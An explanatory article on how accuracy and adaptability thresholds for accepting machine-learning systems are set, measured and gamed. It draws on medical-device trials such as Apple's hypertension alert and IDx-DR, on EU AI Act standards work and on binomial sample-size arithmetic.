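# Accuracy and adaptability thresholds for accepting machine-learning systems: how they are set and gamed

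## What an acceptance threshold is

An acceptance threshold is the score that a machine-learning system must reach on a stated test before anyone may use it. The behaviour of such a system comes from fitting a model to example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can establish that it works by reading its code. Developers instead measure how often it is right on cases with known answers and compare the result with the threshold.

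Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature is a recent example with public figures. The software uses the Apple Watch's optical pulse sensor to detect patterns that suggest high blood pressure, and alerts the wearer when it finds them. Japan approved it on November 5, 2025. The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, the agency that reviews medical devices in Japan, describes the trial behind the decision. In the United States, 2,229 people with no diagnosis of hypertension wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff, twice every morning and twice every night. The trial had two goals, both set beforehand. The software had to alert at least 30% of the people whose cuff readings showed hypertension, and give no alert to at least 90% of the people whose readings did not. It alerted 41.3% of the first group and gave no alert to 92.2% of the second.

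A sign-off like this has a task, a test set, metrics and thresholds. The task here was to detect undiagnosed hypertension in adults aged 22 and over. The test set, which is the labelled data kept out of training and used to score a system, consisted of the trial participants, with blood-pressure cuff readings as the labels. Performance was measured with two metrics, each with its own threshold.

The last part is a rule for what happens after the test. In Japan, passing led to approval, on condition that Apple works with medical societies so that users and doctors understand what the product is for. In the United States, FDA (2025) cleared the same software and agreed to a plan for later versions. Under the plan, Apple may retrain the model or change the alert logic without a new application if a new study shows that the update is non-inferior to the first release, meaning not worse by more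 than a set margin. Apple must return to the agency for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The published American summary records that the feature met its goals but does not give their values. The 30% and 90% figures are public because the Japanese agency published them.

The choice of scoring rule, like the choice of threshold, can decide whether a system passes. For 83 participants, the watch collected too little data to give an answer. PMDA lists 15 of them as having hypertension, and the calculation treats those 15 as misses. It leaves out the other 68, who did not have hypertension. Counting those 68 as errors would lower the 92.2% to 87.6%, below the goal, while counting them as successes would raise it to 92.6%. Counting them as successes is more natural, because the software sends no alert when it lacks data, and no alert is the right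 outcome for someone without hypertension. Leaving them out therefore probably didn't favour Apple.

### Reading a result from 1,000 cases

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. They then run it on new inputs, which is called inference. Inference accuracy is how often its outputs on these new inputs are right. Acceptance tests measure inference accuracy because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them.

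Here is an invented test of a blood-pressure alert on 1,000 people, with rates close to Apple's:

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 120 | 56 | 176 |
| No alert | 180 | 644 | 824 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who truly have the condition: 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Sensitivity is the share of those 300 whom the system detects, 120 of 300, or 40%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly leaves alone, 644 of 700, or 92%. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all answers that are right: 120 plus 644 out of 1,000, or 76.4%. The four quantities hang together:

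accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the numbers above, accuracy is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.764. Accuracy alone can make a useless system look nearly as good as a useful one. A broken watch that never alerts has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so it scores 70% here, only 6.4 points below the useful system. The problem gets worse as the condition becomes rarer. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

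The chance that an alert is right also depends on prevalence. In the table, 120 of 176 alerts are right, or 68%. FDA compared Apple's software with an earlier product, Viz HCM, which looks for a heart-muscle disease in electrocardiograms. Viz HCM has higher specificity, 99.1% against 92.3%, but only 13.7% of its alerts are right, against 70.9% of Apple's, because FDA's calculation assumes that the heart disease affects 2 people in 1,000 and hypertension affects 314. University of Utah Health's *New study reveals gaps in smartwatch's ability to detect undiagnosed high blood* (2026) describes an estimate of what Apple's alerts would mean across the US population, in which the chance that an alert is right depends partly on the wearer's age. PMDA reports that sensitivity also varied with age and, after statistical adjustment, was about two thirds as high in people under 60 as in older people.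 The 30% goal applied to the whole group, so this gap did not affect whether the goal was met.

Lawmakers use "accuracy" more loosely. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, a category that covers many medical devices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act uses the term to mean how well a system performs its intended task, and that it does not prescribe a metric or a number.

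### The decision threshold is something else

Most classifiers produce a score and answer "yes" when it is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. This cut-off is part of the product, unlike the acceptance threshold, which is part of the test. The two are easy to confuse, partly because changing the decision threshold can determine whether the system meets the acceptance threshold.

Suppose the system in the table gives each person a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts anyone above 60. The developers could pick 50 or 70 instead without retraining anything. Against Apple's goals of 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same model on the same 1,000 people might then do as follows:

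| Decision threshold | True alerts (of 300) | False alerts (of 700) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 165 | 105 | 55% | 85% | 76.0% | Fails on specificity |
| 60 | 120 | 56 | 40% | 92% | 76.4% | Passes |
| 70 | 75 | 21 | 25% | 97% | 75.4% | Fails on sensitivity |

The model contains the same information about blood pressure in each row, but the mix of errors changes. Going from 60 to 50 finds 45 more people with hypertension and wrongly flags 49 more without it. Whether that is a good trade depends on the patients and clinics, and the accuracy column is almost no help in deciding. All three versions would have passed an acceptance threshold of 75% on plain accuracy.

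Setting goals for both sensitivity and specificity also guards against accepting a system that alerts people at random. A system that alerts a random 40% of people will alert about 40% of the sick (its sensitivity) and not alert about 60% of the healthy (its specificity). The two figures add up to about 100% whatever share of people it alerts. Apple's two goals add up to 120%, so a random system could meet both only through chance variation in the sample. A single goal doesn't give this protection, because a system can reach 100% sensitivity by alerting everybody or 100% specificity by alerting nobody.

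Since the decision threshold strongly affects the result, it matters who sets it and when. Apple's developers divided their data into four parts, with no person in more than one. According to FDA, they trained on the first part, chose thresholds on the second and checked progress on the third. They opened the fourth only after locking the model against further changes. The clinical trial was separate from this work.

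IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), IDx-DR's trial used a pre-set decision threshold, which an outside contractor locked before the study began. The contractor then kept the manufacturer away from it until the data were final.

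A threshold has to specify whether the observed score or its lower confidence bound must exceed it, as the same trial shows. The system detected 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Success required a pass on both measures. For sensitivity, Abràmoff and colleagues give both an endpoint of 85% and a value of 75% that the formal statistical test had to rule out. The observed sensitivity exceeded both figures. But with only 198 diseased participants, the result was still compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 81.1%, and this lower confidence bound is above 75% but below 85%.

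### Why some error has to be tolerated

An image classifier that gets one picture in fifty wrong may be working as well as its designers ever expected, and unlike a payroll program with the same error rate, it usually has no faulty line of code that a programmer can find and correct. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), the international standard numbered 25059 on the quality of AI systems, uses an existing software term, functional correctness, which means the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". The standard adds a note to this existing definition that AI systems, and machine-learning systems in particular, usually do not achieve functional correctness in every circumstance. Because some errors are expected, it calls for careful measurement of both correct and incorrect results. The draft of a second edition, CEN's *Software engineering*,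 keeps the definition; voting on it closed in March 2026.

The standard defines terms for stating requirements but leaves the numbers to whoever states them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the acceptance threshold as the tolerable size of the gap between the trained model and an ideal one. A laboratory can measure that gap, but deciding how large it may be requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

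It can be hard to measure whether a system meets a threshold. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, identifies the main challenge as the "test oracle problem", in which testers find it hard to determine what the right output would have been and so cannot tell whether a test has passed. In the blood-pressure trial a cuff provided the correct reading, and in the retina trial three experienced readers decided each case by majority vote. A system that summarises contracts or gives advice may have no equivalent of either, in which case a threshold of 90% correct depends on somebody's opinion of what counts as correct. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) has since added requirements and guidance for applying the general software-testing standards to AI systems.

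Some sign-offs also cover adaptability, which is how well a system keeps or regains its accuracy when conditions change, given a stated amount of data or time. For example, a hospital might require that after it replaces its scanners, the system must get back above 90% sensitivity with no more than 200 newly labelled scans. This sense of adaptability is narrower than ISO/IEC's "functional adaptability", which is a system's ability to learn accurately from data or its own past actions and use what it learned in later predictions.

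### What counts as gaming

Gaming a threshold means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. For the blood-pressure alert, that quality is the ability to tell people with hypertension from people without it, among wearers the developers have never seen.

It can be deliberate. A developer whose model falls a little short of both goals can try forty decision cut-offs on the test set and submit one that happens to meet both. That chance advantage won't carry over to a new group of people. Choosing a cut-off is ordinary engineering when it is done on separate data, as Apple's developers did, and for the mix of errors that suits the patients.

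It can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a team trains a model for plain accuracy on skin photographs, of which 2 in 1,000 show melanoma. A model that always answers "no" scores 99.8%, and training that rewards only accuracy can produce a model that does nearly the same. Penalties and audits can deter a developer who cheats, but they don't help when nobody is cheating. The team has to change the metric or the data.

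## How the required accuracy is chosen

Whether 99.8% is good enough depends on what it measures. The figure is for the melanoma app DERM, which the British company Skin Analytics built to analyse photographs of skin lesions. HealthLeaders' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), a summary of an Associated Press story, describes it as the app's accuracy "in ruling out cancer". RatedDoctor's *NICE Approves AI Tool to Triage Skin Cancer* gives it as the negative predictive value for melanoma, the share of the app's "no melanoma" answers that are right. RatedDoctor is not a primary source, but its reading fits the headline better than overall accuracy does.

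Negative predictive value has the same weakness as accuracy. For a program that always answers "no", both equal the share of people without the disease, so the program scores high on both when the disease is rare. DERM's patients are at much higher risk than the general population. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's National Health Service, reports in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* that 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. Always answering "no cancer" would be right for the other 94%. A figure of 99.8% for all skin cancers would therefore be informative, but a figure for melanoma is harder to judge because melanoma is only part of that 6%. RatedDoctor also gives a cancer detection rate of 97%, which is a sensitivity, so a program that always answers "no" would score zero on it.

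### What a combined score hides

Developers often merge several metrics into one score, because one score needs only one threshold. A common choice is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alerts that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Here are two invented melanoma detectors, tested on the same patients, 100 of whom have melanoma:

| | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
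|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 40 | 7 | 90% | 60% | 0.72 |
| Detector B | 90 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 90% | 0.72 |

Both systems pass an acceptance threshold of 0.70 on F1, though A misses four times as many melanomas. A variant of F1 has a setting that gives sensitivity more weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the weight does not change in proportion to the setting. They say a developer who knows how much more a miss matters than a false alarm will therefore still struggle to build that into the score, and an outside auditor will struggle to infer the developer's priorities from the score. They find a plain weighted sum easier to interpret.

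Another popular metric, the AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It summarizes performance across all decision thresholds, but the product will use only one, so a model with a good AUROC can still have a badly placed threshold.

Pooling different tasks can hide even more. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. One model was right on 92.7% of all items but only 31.9% of reconciliation items, which involve checking whether a closing balance follows from the opening balance and a list of transactions. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at judging whether the figures matched, and much less accurate at giving the size of the discrepancy.

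The alternative is to report each metric separately and set a threshold for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the developer still has to decide which errors matter more when choosing the thresholds. For example, Apple's goals for its blood-pressure alert allowed the software to miss up to 70% of people with hypertension but to alert at most 10% of those without it.

### Setting the level from the cost of errors

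The most explicit way to set a level is to put a cost on each kind of error and require the new system to do less expected damage than the present arrangement:

expected loss per person = c_FN × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + c_FP × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Here c_FN is the loss from a false negative (a missed case), and c_FP is the loss from a false positive (a false alarm). Only their ratio affects the decision, so c_FP can be set to 1.

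Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, a miss costs 50 units, and the current test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its misses cost 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.00 per patient and its false alarms cost 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which makes 1.09. A new model has only 85% specificity, so its false alarms cost 0.135. That leaves 0.955 for misses, and the model breaks even if it misses no more than 0.955 ÷ 5 = 19.1% of cases. It needs a sensitivity of about 80.9%. Giving up five points of specificity therefore has to buy less than one point of sensitivity. In general:

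extra sensitivity needed = (c_FP ÷ c_FN) × ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence) × specificity given up

The answer moves a long way when the costs or the prevalence change. This table keeps the same current test and the same 85% specificity:

| Cost of a miss, counted in false alarms | Sensitivity needed at 10% prevalence | Sensitivity needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 80.9% | 89.9% |
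| 10 | 84.5% | Impossible |
| 5 | 89.0% | Impossible |
| 2 | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a model that found every case would do more harm than the current test, because it would raise more false alarms. A threshold calculated for a specialist clinic can be far too lenient for the general population, where the disease is rarer, even if people judge the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm the same way in both settings.

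A useful comparison is with sending every patient to a specialist without any test. In the example, this would miss nobody and cause 0.90 false alarms per patient. The current test is worse, because its misses and false alarms together are as bad as 1.09 false alarms per patient when a miss counts as 50. To beat referring everyone, the new model would need a sensitivity above 84.7%, compared with 80.9% to beat the current test. Referring everyone is better than the current test whenever a miss is more than 40.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the clinic's staff find the idea of referring everyone absurd, they probably think a miss is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the ratio they wrote down was too high.

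The method can also conflict with a threshold set another way. In the invented blood-pressure test in the previous section, lowering the decision threshold from 60 to 50 found 45 more people with hypertension and caused 49 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is at least 10% worse than a false alarm. But the version with the lower decision threshold failed because its specificity was below the required 90%.

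These calculations depend on the cost ratio, which is hard to defend. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that using one assumes that a patient's death and a health service's efficiency can be measured on the same scale, which some ethicists dispute. The formula also gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, though the thousandth is a greater burden on a clinic with a full waiting list. The formula's advantage is that critics can see its assumptions and substitute others.

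### Human or incumbent performance

A hospital that can't agree on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm may find it easier to agree that software should be at least as good as the doctors who do the job now. But dermatologists differ in accuracy, so the hospital has to choose whether to compare the software with the average one or the best one. If the software has higher sensitivity but lower specificity than the dermatologists, the hospital still has to decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. It also has to test the software and the dermatologists on the same lesions, since 85% accuracy on easy lesions may be worse than 80% on hard ones.

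How well a system must perform relative to people depends on its job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a general practitioner first. They argue that software replacing the dermatologists' checks has to perform better than the dermatologists, but that lower performance may be enough if the software only adds a check to the general practitioner's visit. A system that only sorts patients by urgency might also be acceptable even if it performs worse than the procedure it replaces. They also mention reasons to demand more of software than of people, including that patients may find its decisions harder to contest and that it may be biased.

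When software does something that nobody did before, the developer has no existing practice to compare it with and has to ask directly which harms are acceptable. Apple's hypertension alert is close to this case, because most people with undiagnosed hypertension were not getting a monthly check from anyone.

Comparing each update with the version it replaces can also let accuracy decline over time. If a regulator allows each update to lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates can all pass and together lose 10 points. Apple's agreement with the FDA avoids this by comparing later versions with the first release.

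### A system-wide risk budget

It is also possible to start from the harm that a whole service may cause and work back to the software. Take a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 urgent skin referrals a year. At NICE's rate of 6%, 600 of these patients have cancer. If the managers decide that the service may miss at most 12 cancers a year, and nobody checks the software's negative answers, it may miss 2% and needs a sensitivity of 98%. If a later check catches half of what the software misses, the software may miss 24, and 96% is enough:

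required sensitivity = 1 − allowed misses ÷ (number of cases × share of misses that later checks let through)

Unlike in the cost method, the required accuracy here depends on patient volume. If the clinic doubles its patients but keeps the limit of 12, the requirement without a later check rises from 98% to 99%.

Safeguards have to be placed where they can catch the software's errors. According to NICE, a dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM identifies as cancerous or pre-cancerous. Patients with lesions it identifies as benign are discharged quickly, according to RatedDoctor. The dermatologist can therefore correct false alarms but will not see most of the missed cancers, so keeping those within the allowed rate depends almost entirely on the software. NICE considers the software's use less certain for patients with black or brown skin, so it requires an additional review by a health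 professional for them while more evidence is collected.

The weak point is the estimate of how many errors the later check will catch. A blurred photograph can mislead both the software and the reviewer. If the reviewer misses half of all errors in general but nearly all of the software's errors, the clinic that settled for 96% will miss almost twice as many cancers as it planned.

Ahuja measured something similar for the financial documents, allowing errors in at most 1% of the finished items after a person had checked those with the lowest confidence ratings. Ahuja used half of the cases to work out how many items the person had to check, then tested the rule on the other half. When a tool gave no confidence rating, the person had to check everything. When it cited its sources and rated its confidence, the person had to check 49% of items, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit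 in 17 of 20 configurations, each a combination of a model, a task and a way of running it. Having the tool also check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but only 16 of the 20 configurations stayed within the limit. A tool well short of 99% accuracy can therefore meet a 1% limit if its confidence ratings help the person find its errors, though a rule that worked in a pilot will sometimes fail on the next batch.

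### Precedent and feasibility

Many developers set the required accuracy by looking up what earlier products had to achieve. Shrestha (2025) recommends this in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*. Shrestha, a partner at a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, used language models to extract acceptance criteria and results from the public summaries of 784 AI medical devices that the agency had allowed onto the market. The median criterion was 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, this is a little below the endpoint of 0.85 in the IDx-DR eye-disease trial. The median results were higher than the median criteria, at 0.896 for sensitivity and 0.925 for specificity.

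Shrestha advises starting with a reasonable guess, such as 0.80, and then looking for support. The best support is a performance requirement that the FDA has set for that type of device, followed by the predicate (an earlier device that the manufacturer names as a comparison), other devices, the medical literature and, last, expert opinion. If the predicate's summary gives only a result and no criterion, the rule of thumb for sensitivity and specificity is to subtract 0.1 from the result and round to the nearest 0.05. Shrestha's stated aim is to avoid a criterion so high that it requires more rounds of development, or so low that the FDA may ask for a higher one and delay the application.

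Shrestha checked only a sample of the extracted data by hand and acknowledges that the data probably contain some errors. A bigger problem is that the data include only devices that reached the market, so the medians describe what has been enough in the past. They combine every kind of disease and don't measure whether patients were better off. The rule of thumb could also lower standards step by step, because it sets no minimum. A predicate with a sensitivity of 0.90 supports a criterion of 0.80. If the new device scores exactly 0.80 and becomes the predicate for the next one, the rule gives 0.70. FDA reviewers can stop this by objecting.

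Required accuracy can also be based on what is feasible, which is similar to following precedent. MLPerf, a benchmark for computing hardware, sets its accuracy targets from what a reference model has already reached. This is sensible for comparing the speed of chips, where the target only has to prevent anyone from gaining speed by sacrificing accuracy. It would be the wrong way to decide whether a medical device is safe, because the best model available may not be good enough to use.

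### The European Union's rule without a number

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act lets the provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market, choose both the method and the accuracy figure. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the provider has to list and justify its metrics in writing and state the expected accuracy overall and for the groups of people concerned. Most providers then assess their own compliance, but some systems, probably including melanoma detectors, need an outside assessor.

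Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Providers don't have to use them, but a provider that follows a standard the EU has officially listed is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards on subjects including accuracy, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The deadline was August 31, 2025, but the work ran late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure to speed it up.

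The accuracy rules have since moved to another document. In February 2026 they were in a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", which was about to go to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives August 4, 2026 as its start date.

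The new draft standard probably won't set a required accuracy figure. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing when accuracy was still in prEN 18229-2, expected the standard to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They expected it to leave the acceptable level of accuracy to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. The draft's new reference number is no reason to expect otherwise. High-risk systems include software for hiring, policing and medicine, and no single sensitivity figure could suit them all. More specific documents on computer vision and language processing are in preparation and may narrow the choice of metric.

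Lawmakers have also postponed the duties. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment and credit decisions, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the new date as August 2, 2028. Medical devices belong to this later group.

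### Why write a number down at all

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that value judgements enter long before anyone sets the threshold. Choosing or combining metrics means weighing one kind of error against another, and setting the threshold determines how much of that error people must accept. Two doctors who accept every figure in a test report can still disagree about using the system, because one worries more than the other about missing a melanoma. The paper concludes that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers, and that providers should document the reasons for their choices. It also concedes that letting providers choose is risky, since they may choose badly or rely on a superficial test.

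*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lists measuring performance without defining an absolute acceptance threshold as one of the ways a company can fall short of the AI Act. A promise to be "better than baseline" does not count as a threshold, and neither does one that covers only the model and leaves out the rest of the system. Article 9 of the Act partly supports this position, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. The paper's experiments test how well software can find such gaps in 41 questionnaire answers about nine systems. They provide no evidence that companies with fixed thresholds cause less harm.

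Both papers can be right, because a provider can admit that requiring 95% sensitivity is a value judgement and still write that requirement down before the test. Other people can then object to the judgement, and the provider can't quietly accept 91% after seeing the result.

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) examines a Brazilian government project that set no required accuracy for its classifier. The classifier sorts citizens' proposals by theme. Brazil's national participation platform had collected more than 60,000 of them, too many for officials to read. From 43 project documents covering 15 months and interviews with six people, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. The team had written down 38 of these, but none of the 17 that defined success.

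The project had no shared numerical threshold. One team member expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it. The data scientists could report an F1 score, but it meant little to the others involved. Subject experts looked at examples instead and judged one batch still very far off, without saying what would be good enough. Managers also had to consider the political question of whether the classifier was mature enough not to damage the platform's credibility. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the results were useful to their intended users, or that the finished classifier had gone into production.

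Without an accuracy threshold, nobody could say whether the classifier was ready, and the experts' complaints gave the engineers no target. A threshold would not have solved every problem, though. The team members disagreed about the categories, and a proposal could belong to three or four of them while the classifier assigned at most two, so "90% correct" would have been measured against disputed answers. This evidence also comes from a single project, on which the lead researcher worked as an engineer.

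Ahuja's study sets exact thresholds, but one person chose them. To pass its production test, a tool had to be right on at least 99% of items and give identical output when run again on the same input. At least 95% of its citations had to exist in the source document. Its confidence ratings had to separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Of 72 configurations, 32 passed this test, while 57 passed a simple demonstration that required one fully correct run on one case.

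Ahuja says these bars are one operator's view of what a regulated firm needs, and publishes them so that others can dispute them. The result depends heavily on where the bars are set. On one task, checking names against a list, average accuracy was 98.3%, which would have passed a bar of 98%. Bars this strict also require a nearly perfect answer key. Ahuja found a mistake in one key that had caused two models' correct answers to be marked wrong. A third model had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

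## How sample size and error margins decide a pass

A test score only estimates a system's true accuracy, which is the share of answers it would get right over an unlimited supply of cases of the same kind, and a small test gives a rough estimate. Ahuja required tools to be right on at least 99% of items, but scored each configuration on only about 71 items on average. With 71 items, one error gives 98.6%, so only a perfect score passes. A tool with a true accuracy of 96% would still get a perfect score about one time in 18.

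### Two rules for the same score

The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to treat each case as an independent draw, in which the system is right with a fixed probability p. That probability is its true accuracy. The chance of exactly k right answers in n cases then follows the binomial formula:

P(k right) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose a buyer requires 95% accuracy and tests a system on 200 cases, of which it gets 190 right. The system passes if the buyer compares its score with the threshold, but fails if the buyer uses the lower confidence bound instead. At 95% confidence, that bound is the true accuracy at which a system would have only a 5% chance of getting 190 or more cases right, which is a little under 92%. The system would need 196 right answers, or 98%, to pass on the bound.

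The calculation is simplest for a system that makes no errors. The chance of n right answers in a row is p^n, so a flawless run shows an accuracy of at least p once p^n is no larger than α:

n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(p)

At 95% confidence, 59 straight successes show 95% accuracy and 299 show 99%. Allowing a few errors makes the test longer:

| Accuracy to show, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
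|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The number of test cases needed grows quickly when errors are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that software reading financial documents would need about 2,995 error-free cases to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. It proposes letting such software work without review only if the upper bound on the rate of each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or currency, is below a limit set by the process owner.

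Recent proposals for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, also use bounds. *READY or Not* (2026) uses one set of cases to choose the confidence level above which an agent may act alone. It then fixes that level and computes a 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate from 375 other cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets an agent adopt a change to itself only if the lower bound on the improvement exceeds a margin that matters in practice. A large gain measured on few cases may therefore count as inconclusive.

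### How often good and bad systems pass

A test can go wrong by accepting a system that is below the requirement (false acceptance) or by rejecting one that is above it (false rejection). The binomial formula gives the chance of passing for any true accuracy. Here are three tests of the same 95% requirement:

| True accuracy | 200 cases, score at least 95% (up to 10 errors) | 200 cases, lower bound at least 95% (up to 4 errors) | 59 cases, no errors |
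|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 17% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 95% | 58% | 3% | 5% |
| 97% | 96% | 28% | 17% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 63% | 30% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 95% | 55% |

When the score is compared with the threshold, a system whose true accuracy is two points below the threshold passes one time in six, and its developer may be able to retest it until it passes. Comparing the bound with the threshold nearly rules that out, but it rejects a system with 97% accuracy almost three times in four. The 59-case test needs few cases and protects the buyer about as well, but even a system with 99% accuracy fails it 45% of the time.

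A larger test reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 cases, the bound rule allows 38 mistakes, and a system with 97% accuracy passes about 94% of the time, instead of 28% with the smaller test.

"95% confidence" means that a system at or below the required accuracy has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a system that passed is good enough. Suppose developers submit 100 systems to the 59-case test, 80 with a true accuracy just under 95% and 20 with 99%. About 4 of the weak ones and 11 of the strong ones will pass, so roughly a quarter of the accepted systems will be below the required accuracy.

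The choice of α therefore depends on how many weak systems are submitted and how bad each mistake is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A regulator treats deploying an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. Under the paper's model, the regulator then needs at least 915 trials with no failures to exclude a harm that occurs once in 100, 9,204 for one that occurs once in 1,000 and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000. According to the paper, the first of these is well within reach of current practice and the last is out of reach.

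### The IDx-DR trial

The trial of IDx-DR, the eye-disease detector described earlier, shows how much a pass depends on which number the lower bound has to exceed. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The main analysis covered 819 of them, 198 of whom had the disease, and the system detected 173 of those cases. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. (The published sensitivity comes from a regression model; the plain fraction is 87.4%.) Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a web copy of the FDA's summary of its decision, calls the trial's endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity performance thresholds.

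The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, with at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system at that level. The 85% was the sensitivity the planners assumed when calculating how many participants they needed. For specificity, the corresponding figures were 77.5% and 82.5%.

By an exact binomial calculation, a system could have passed on sensitivity by detecting 161 of the 198 participants with the disease (81.3%), and on specificity by correctly clearing 502 of the 621 without it (80.8%). Both scores are below the published endpoints. To rule out a sensitivity below 85%, IDx-DR would have needed to detect 179 people with the disease (90.4%), and it detected 173. On this stricter reading, its specificity does clear the published endpoint, because the lower bound was 86.5%.

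The sample-size arithmetic helps explain the 75%. A standard approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the level to rule out and p₁ is the performance the planners expect. The tolerated chance of false acceptance sets z₁ (1.96 for 2.5%), and the tolerated chance of false rejection sets z₂ (1.04 for 15%, 1.28 for 10%). With p₀ at 75%, p₁ at 85% and a 15% chance of false rejection, the formula gives 149 diseased participants. With p₀ at 77.5%, p₁ at 82.5% and a 10% chance, it gives 682 healthy ones. The trial planned for these same numbers.

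Ruling out 80% instead of 75% would have required 533 participants with the disease, and so well over 2,000 people in total. Abràmoff and colleagues say the hypotheses reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. The level of performance the trial had to rule out therefore depended partly on how large a trial the company could run.

For AEYE-DS, a competing product for the same disease, *Protocol AEYE-DS-001* (2021) required the lower bounds to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, another copy of an FDA summary, the system found 53 of 57 people with the disease, or 93.0%. The lower bound was 83.3%, and one more miss would have put that bound below 82%.

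The two trials would treat the same system very differently. This table gives the chance of passing the sensitivity test in each:

| True sensitivity | IDx-DR trial (161 of 198 needed) | AEYE-DS trial (53 of 57 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | Under 1% |
| 85% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 31% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 84% |

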